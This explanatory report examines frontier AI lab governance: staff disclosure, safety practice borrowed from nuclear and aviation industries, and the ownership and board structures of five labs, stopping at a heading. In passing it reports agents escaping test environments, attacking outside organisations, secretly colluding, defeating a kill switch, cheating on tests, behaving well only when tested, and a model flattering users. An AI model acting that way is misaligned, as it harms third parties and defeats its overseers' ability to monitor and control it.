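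Labs have good reasons to guard their designs. A rival that learns how to make a model more capable can catch up without paying for the research, and a leak may spread dangerous techniques as well as profitable ones. OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and the dismissed researchers feared a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and publishing the method could start that race.

Outsiders have repeatedly found problems that OpenAI had not disclosed. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch and two other advocates (2026), notes that the company acknowledged the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced it. OpenAI also kept quiet about its agents' takeover of a German wiki until independent researchers discovered it. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but answered subpoenas mostly with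 public material and redacted documents. If that is true, even regulators with legal powers may need insiders to tell them what to ask for.

A written rule on what staff may share would protect secrets and employees better than leaving each researcher to guess. Anthropic adopted one when it gave METR access that autumn. Under that rule, staff should share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures. The dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI for clear rules like these, and they feared the company would use their case as a reason to stop working with METR.

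According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Employees can point Apollo towards a problem, but Apollo cannot publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

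### Acting together

Employees who object as a group are harder to dismiss than one person. More than 1,100 employees of several major AI developers had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter when it appeared in July 2026. They wanted the US government to help slow AI development through an international effort, so that safety research could catch up. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Wang later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

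According to the dismissed researchers, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. That is between 5% and 9% of the company's staff, depending on how much of its planned expansion it had completed. OpenAI could not dismiss that many people without seriously damaging its work. But signing a letter to the government is much less risky for an employee than refusing to work on a launch. Staff put the most pressure on OpenAI's leadership in November 2023, when they used a mass threat to resign to bring Altman back.

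US labour law protects employees, other than managers, who act together over their pay and working conditions. It is uncertain whether the law would protect a campaign about the harm a model might do to the public.

At Google DeepMind, staff have organised mainly against military work. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the lab, signed an internal letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. When *TIME* reported on the letter that August, four employees said they had received no meaningful response. Google said its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at sensitive military work. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that around 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 staff protested over classified US military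 work.

A British union with enough support can force an employer to recognise it, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google staff could use this to seek limits on the long working weeks before a launch. They could bargain over military customers or release decisions only if Google agreed to discuss them.

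## Do the labs manage risk as nuclear plants and airlines do?

In October 2026 David Robinson argued in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", that frontier labs should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Robinson had worked on OpenAI's safety reports and its Preparedness Framework. The Indian Express says he helped draft the framework, while The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he claimed to have led the drafting.

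### Robinson's argument

Robinson mainly objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing systems in steps and fixing problems as they appear, which he calls trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. He doesn't blame his former colleagues, whom he calls smart and hard-working, but he thinks the technology now requires "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

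The total damage from failures can grow even while a lab gets better at preventing them. Suppose a lab has eight serious failures in one year, each doing one unit of damage. If the number of failures then halves each year but the average damage per failure quadruples, the total damage doubles each year, from 8 units to 16 and then 32. Robinson's evidence that this is happening is the incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped from tests, but one summer is too short to establish a trend.

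Robinson, quoted in Mint, wants labs to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also says researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable systems. He argues that present tests can't establish this because a model may recognise a test and behave well only during it. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he also thinks stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the companies. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

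OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was tightening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. These changes are sensible, but they mostly address weaknesses that the summer's incidents exposed, and they don't answer Robinson's objection to finding weaknesses through incidents.

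### Five practices from hazardous industries

#### Independent layers of protection

A typical nuclear plant has several barriers between its fuel and the public, including metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel and a containment building. If three layers of protection each fail once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, all three will fail once in a million times. The risk is higher if one event can disable several layers. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and caused a tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators, so three reactors lost their cooling.

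Anthropic and OpenAI use similar layers of protection against misuse. Their system cards describe training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring how customers use the model. But many filters are AI models too, so a cleverly disguised request might get past several layers at once.

The labs have much weaker protection against models that escape their control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published frameworks of 12 companies and called their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Most of the frameworks described open research questions instead of measures. Robinson also cited a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. An agent's own ability may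 cause its safeguards to fail together, since a model that can hack its way out of a test environment may also be able to disable the software that monitors it.

#### Incident reports without blame

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme in which American pilots and other aviation staff can report their own mistakes. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, partly to share lessons between plants.

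Staff at the labs use anonymous hotlines mainly to report other people's wrongdoing, while NASA's scheme encourages people to admit their own errors. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but compulsory reporting does not make people willing to reveal a near miss. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. None of the labs has announced a scheme like NASA's.

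#### Licensed operators

Everyone at the controls of an American reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They must pass a written exam and an operating test, and retrain regularly. Airline pilots also need licences and must keep passing checks. Because these licences belong to individuals, an operator or pilot who follows a dangerous order may lose the right to work anywhere in the profession.

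Nobody at a frontier lab needs a personal licence to start a training run or to connect a thousand agents to the internet. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, but that would have regulated companies rather than the people doing the work. An exam for individuals would be hard to write because the field has no settled rules for operating many agents safely.

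The labs could still recruit people who have run a control room or investigated air crashes, as Robinson suggests. They already employ biologists and security specialists, but knowing how a pathogen spreads is different from knowing how to organise a dangerous operation. None of the labs publishes how many of its staff have experience of organising one.

#### Authority to stop work

A reactor shuts down automatically when certain measurements pass preset limits. A licensed operator can shut it down sooner, and an airline captain can refuse to take off, both without the approval of anyone responsible for sales.

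The Responsible Scaling Officer in Anthropic's 2024 policy came closest to this. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, scored 25%, and the other eight companies scored zero. The researchers also noted that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who can veto a decision.

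Labs do sometimes stop work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations in summer 2026 after models broke out of test environments. In August, *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) discussed OpenAI's decision to slow its frontier work over safety concerns. But the labs acted after something had gone wrong. These cases don't show that an evaluator on duty could have ended a test when the first strange result appeared.

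Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman as saying they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this delayed launches. Engineers set a reactor's limits before the plant starts up, which leaves less room for judgement.

#### Outside inspection

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and it can also criticise the aviation regulator, the FAA, because it is independent of it.

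The UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit evaluators can examine unreleased models only with the companies' consent. The outside analysts that AI executives agreed to bring in after a White House meeting in September 2026 also need that consent, an arrangement The Straits Times describes as self-regulation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself.

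Aviation shows that regulators can also rely too much on the company they inspect. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and FAA officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An evaluator who has to rely on a lab's description of its own monitoring system could make the same mistake.

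### Why dangerous organisations fail or succeed

Researchers disagree about how much these practices can achieve. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. These operations seemed to have far fewer serious accidents than their dangers would suggest, and the group called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), attributed this reliability to five habits:

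- treating small failures as signs of larger problems
- resisting simple explanations
- paying close attention to front-line work
- preparing to recover from errors that happen anyway
- letting the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank

On this theory, a lab with these habits should have fewer serious incidents than a rival with equally capable models. Its staff would investigate an odd line in a log even when the model had passed the test. The Berkeley researchers also thought such organisations couldn't rely on trial and error, because one failure might do more harm than the lesson was worth. Robinson makes a similar point about AI.

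A carrier's crew, however, repeats similar operations thousands of times with familiar aircraft, while a lab replaces its models every few months. The researchers had also chosen organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell how many others had the same habits and still had a disaster.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island, was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. Such systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966 a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked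 coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

A swarm of AI agents acting on live computer systems fits Perrow's description well. Albergotti wrote that OpenAI's models had secretly conspired with one another before they escaped, the sort of interaction designers may fail to anticipate. Training is more loosely coupled, because engineers can pause a run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

Perrow's theory predicts accidents with agents even at careful labs. It favours using fewer agents, slowing them down and limiting their connections over adding filters. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power, the industry Robinson wants the labs to imitate. But he gave no precise measure of complexity, which makes it easy to call a system complex after it has failed. And commercial flying has become very safe, although he classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled.

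The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that he mostly sided with Perrow, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the optimists.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how an organisation can become less safe without anyone deciding to take a reckless risk. Hot gas repeatedly damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers came to accept limited damage. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the "normalisation of deviance". The evening before the January 1986 launch, engineers at the manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. A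 seal failed the next morning and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that NASA's staff had largely followed the rules.

At a lab, this might begin with a model that cheats on a test or exceeds the limits of its task without hurting anyone. Staff might record it as known behaviour, see it slightly more often in the next model, and find no reason to stop. An outsider could compare successive system cards to check whether the lab is tolerating more of the same behaviour. Robinson described the 2026 incidents as "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. If he is right, people in the labs were already used to the conditions that led to the incidents.

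Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clearly explaining why. Vaughan's theory would predict this, but ordinary competition could also cause it. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies announced about a week apart, also have more than one possible explanation. Perrow's theory easily explains why both labs had an incident, but supporters of the high-reliability theory could reply that neither lab had the right habits.

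### The defence of iterative deployment

OpenAI argues that developers cannot predict everything that will happen when millions of people use a model. In April 2025, for example, an updated version of GPT-4o flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that OpenAI had not tested for before release. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update and said it would test for the problem in future. However, some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, and the company had released it anyway because other results looked good. OpenAI might have caught the fault earlier if it had paid more attention to this small warning.

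Small failures can also teach a company what to fix before larger ones happen. Aviation and nuclear power developed many of their rules after accidents, some of which killed hundreds of people. Robinson wants the labs to adopt those lessons without first having such disasters themselves, but that will work only where they face similar dangers.

Engineers' usual methods also depend on knowing what could go wrong. Reactor fuel overheats when cooling fails, so engineers can list the ways cooling might fail, estimate the probability of each and add them up. American regulators use a benchmark of serious core damage less than once per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Nobody can make a comparable list for a model whose abilities may surprise its developers. All 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to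 zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Robinson partly concedes the point by asking for new science, which would be unnecessary if existing methods were enough.

The case for learning from use is strong when failures are visible, limited and reversible, as they were with the flattering model. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons it may fail for more capable systems. Some harms could be permanent or global, leaving no chance to apply the lesson. Abilities may improve faster than safeguards, and a model might conceal what it can do. Competition also gives a company a reason to move on before it has understood its last failure.

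Releasing models gradually does not protect anyone from accidents before release. The agents in the summer's incidents escaped while the companies were testing them. The labs may have learned from these incidents, but the organisations the agents attacked had not agreed to take part in the tests.

Nuclear safety methods are more useful for keeping a model inside a test environment than for alignment. Security engineers can list the ways out, check each one and add barriers that don't all depend on the same software. They don't need a complete theory of how a model thinks to notice that it has internet access it shouldn't have. But these barriers would not show that a model outside the test environment has safe aims, so the case for new alignment science remains.

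### Outside scores of safety culture

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, drew their criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it copied the best available answer to each criterion:

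| Area | Median company | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing decisions | 20% | 75% |

A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every measure would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where labs can borrow tested arrangements from other industries. For example, seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, although internal auditing is an established profession.

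Culture is one of six parts of the study's governance score, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. Governance is in turn one of four areas, so if all areas and parts counted equally, culture would make up about 4% of the total. Anthropic's 34% is therefore a score for its written risk management and is weak evidence of how its staff behave.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades cover areas such as risk assessment, current harms, information sharing and governance, but culture has no separate grade. Reviewers could consider whether a company had a whistleblowing policy, for example, but could not see what happened when somebody used it.

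Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they focused more on whether a commitment existed than on how good it was, and that scoring required judgement. Their scores can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy about two months after the study appeared.

The law may also encourage companies to write documents that would score badly. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise would score better but be easier to enforce. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a vague framework, even at a lab with excellent habits. A lab could also publish an impressive framework and overrule the people who try to apply it. Robinson's resignation is a reason not to rely on documents, because OpenAI had both a framework and a long series of safety reports.

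The nuclear and airline industries also observe people at work. Review teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations visit plants, observe shifts and interview staff, while airlines can put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Evaluators inside the labs could similarly attend launch meetings, if companies let them, and record how often somebody raised a concern, how long it took to get an answer and whether the launch date changed.

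## How do the labs' owners, boards and legal duties differ from an ordinary company's?

A regulator can order a nuclear plant or an airline to stop operating. At a frontier lab, executives and directors usually make that decision themselves, so it matters who chooses them and whose interests the law requires them to consider. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are or belong to companies that answer to shareholders in roughly the usual way. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and each has an unusual body with power over its board.

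### The ordinary Delaware corporation

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts specialise in business disputes. Shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. The directors appoint the chief executive and oversee the business. They owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first.

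Judges rarely overrule directors' business decisions because, under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors with no personal interest in a decision were well informed and honestly thought it best for the company. Suppose the board of an ordinary AI company delays a launch by three months, at a cost of $1 billion. The board can explain that a disaster would cost more in lawsuits and lost customers, and a shareholder who sues over the delay will almost certainly lose.

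Directors face legal trouble if they openly and permanently put other people's welfare ahead of shareholders' returns. In 2010 a Delaware court heard a complaint by eBay, a part-owner of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, about a takeover defence that the site's founders had adopted to preserve its culture of community service. The judge struck down the defence and wrote that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot make it their policy not to maximise its economic value for shareholders.

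Any shareholder, however small, can sue directors on the company's behalf after asking the board to act or showing that the board could not consider the request fairly. Any money recovered goes to the company. After the two 737 MAX crashes, for example, a Delaware court let shareholders pursue Boeing's directors for failing to monitor the safety of its aircraft, and the directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle. But the suit was about the damage to Boeing, so the victims' families had to bring their own claims, and a member of the public who merely feared a third crash could not have sued the directors.

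### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding document, the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) traced this wording through several years of filings. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the named benefit, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes almost the same list of interests from the company's prospectus.

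PBC status makes it safer for directors to be cautious but does not require them to be. The law does not give the three interests any particular weight, and directors meet their duty if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve their decision. The board that delayed its launch could therefore say openly that it was protecting strangers at its shareholders' expense. But a board that launched on time could say that it had weighed the danger against the product's benefits, and a court would probably accept that too.

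Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) over how they balance profit and public benefit. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI is unlisted, and at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion a 2% stake would cost about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares are enough. A listing therefore makes directors much easier to sue, but the investors who gain this right may well think the company is too cautious.

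The public and other intended beneficiaries cannot sue to enforce the balance. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, so the public may not see how the company assesses itself. The law does not require an outside auditor. Since 2020, shareholders have been able to turn a Delaware PBC into an ordinary corporation by a simple majority, unless its certificate requires a larger majority.

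Nobody has much experience of how this law works at very large companies. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. It needed more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

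In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both had authority over the nonprofit because it was a Delaware charity with its assets in California, and attorneys general are responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purpose.

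OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, slightly smaller than Microsoft's. Both stakes have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI closed another funding round in March 2026. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation holds special shares that let it appoint every director of the company and remove any of them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

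#### The attorneys general's conditions

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
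- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see the information that its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

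The condition on directors' decisions goes well beyond ordinary PBC law, because it bars directors from weighing shareholders' returns when they decide safety questions. It leaves open what counts as a safety question. Releasing a model that is good at hacking clearly counts. Shortening the interval between releases may reduce the time for testing, but it could equally be called a business matter.

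OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over a launch than any other such body at the five labs. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when the board made Zico Kolter the committee's chair and gave the committee authority to delay a release. It can do so without persuading a majority of the company's board or dismissing anyone.

The committee is not fully independent of OpenAI. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, and Kolter was the only exception. The other three members of his four-person committee therefore helped to govern the company whose releases they could halt. The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Even if its stake had fallen to 20%, it would be worth about $170 billion at the March 2026 valuation. The Foundation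 can spend that wealth on good causes, but its directors know that a long delay to a release could reduce it.

If OpenAI broke these conditions, the attorneys general could take it to court. Ordinary PBC law doesn't offer the public this route, though it is indirect, because individuals can only complain to the attorneys general and hope they act. Musk, as a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose himself. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026), a judge dismissed his case after the jury found that he had sued too late. So the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose.

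### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divides profits and power among five classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
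| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |

Extra votes for founders are common in the technology industry. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's share structure separates votes from ownership more completely than most. The founders own about 10% of the company. If each of them gave away 98% of their shares, together they would own about 0.2% and still control 50.1% of the vote.

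Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they can't form a majority, the share's vote follows that of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. This would slow down any investor who wanted to replace the board.

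The Trust is the more unusual part. Anthropic created it in 2023 to give people with no financial interest in the company a say over who governs it. It has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant in October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

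The Trust is supposed to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for it. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such a body may be able to choose capable directors, but it would need advice to judge whether a test result was alarming.

#### How many directors the Trust chooses

Anthropic's prospectus gives the Trust a majority of the seven-seat board. Before the listing, the Trust elected four directors, though one of those seats was vacant when loops described the arrangement in early October.

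Under the new rules, the Trust elects three directors, and shareholders elect three more in a vote where the founders hold a majority. The Trust nominates the seventh, but according to Head Topics, appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The founders can therefore probably block the director the Trust needs for a majority.

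A Nasdaq rule helps explain how the founders got this influence. Listed companies normally need an independent nominating committee, but the rule exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The Trust's power over the board therefore let Anthropic give a founder a say over the Trust's own nominee.

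#### How shareholders can change the Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the percentage required. loops found no rule in the certificate of incorporation for overriding the Trust and assumed that any such rule was in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. A voting agreement between the shareholders and the Trust was also not public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it limited the trustees' choice of directors.

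Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees vote on such matters through their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This arrangement makes it harder for outside investors to dismantle the Trust for profit. It protects the Trust less from the founders, because the employees who could refuse to help them also work for them.

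### A disputed launch at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days. The head of evaluations reports that it is dangerously good at breaking into networks and that its safeguards are not ready. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to keep the date.

The trustees can't order him to wait, because the prospectus denies them authority over strategy and daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They also may not hear of the dispute in time. Anthropic's pre-listing certificate required it to notify the Trust before certain actions, and loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to another organisation. That is different from letting customers use the model on Anthropic's own servers.

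If the trustees find out, they can give advice and speak to the directors they chose. Two of those directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, form the board's safety and risk committee. They can question Amodei and the head of evaluations and bring the matter to the full board, which has the authority to postpone the launch.

A majority of the seven-member board is four. If the Trust's three directors want to delay a launch and the three elected by the founders do not, the seventh director decides. If that seat is empty, the vote is tied. The certificate in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule survived, Amodei could approve the launch himself.

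The Trust can replace any of its three directors. This helps if one of them has sided with Amodei, but adds no votes if all three already oppose him. Removing the seventh director would require the nominating committee's consent. The trustees would also have to find and elect a replacement within ten days.

Anthropic's Trust can't dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but four directors could. If the board did remove him, the founders would still elect three directors and could ask employees to help them change the Trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

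The arrangement works better in the opposite case, where Amodei wants to delay the model and investors object. The investors could neither replace the board nor outvote the founders, and PBC law would support a delay that reduced profits. Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious founders better than it restrains reckless ones. The Trust would have more influence in a long disagreement, such as one over yearly cuts to safety staff, because trustees would have time to choose directors who cared about the issue.

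### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind, chooses its leaders and funds it. Shareholders elect Alphabet's directors, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

DeepMind's founders wanted more independence. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they secured a promise of an ethics board, but Google never published its membership. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but Google ended the talks shortly before *The Wall Street Journal* reported on them in May 2021. According to the *Journal*, senior managers had proposed a structure like those of nonprofit groups because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The *Journal* also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of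 DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders had little leverage to make Google give up control, since they had already sold it the company and Google was paying for the research. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their restrictions before or while raising money, when investors who disliked the terms could decline to invest.

Meta is an ordinary listed corporation, but its other shareholders can't overrule its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2025 he held about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. He can replace any director, so directors know he can remove them if they oppose him on a launch. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that for years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

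A lawsuit against Meta also tested whether shareholders can sue on behalf of society. James McRitchie, a shareholder with a broad range of investments, argued that Meta's pursuit of profit harmed the wider economy and so his other investments. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed the case, ruling that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. A pension fund that sued an AI company because it feared a dangerous model would hurt everything else it owned would probably lose for the same reason.

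xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up this status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own public purpose. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and left power concentrated in Musk's hands. By comparison, Anthropic spreads founder control among seven people.

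SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before they can sue on its behalf. Christopher's *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* put SpaceX's planned valuation at $1.8 trillion. If SpaceX set the maximum threshold, shareholders would need about $54 billion worth of shares to bring such a suit against its directors over a reckless launch.

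### The five labs compared

| Lab | Legal form | Who elects the board | Directors' duties | Who can sue over those duties | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation | Balance three interests, but consider only the mission on safety | Holders of 2% of the shares; attorneys general can enforce their conditions | Chief executive, board, Safety and Security Committee |
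| Anthropic | Listed Delaware PBC | The Trust and the founders | Balance three interests | Holders of 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less | Chief executive, board majority |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin in control | Serve Alphabet and its shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders | DeepMind's and Google's executives, Alphabet's board |
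| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg in control | Serve the company and its shareholders | Shareholders | Zuckerberg, or a board that he can replace |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk in control | Serve SpaceX and its shareholders | SpaceX's shareholders, subject to any minimum stake | Musk, or SpaceX's board |

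The table lists powers inside each company. A court or government may also be able to stop a release under other laws.

### Who has a claim on the labs

#### Investors

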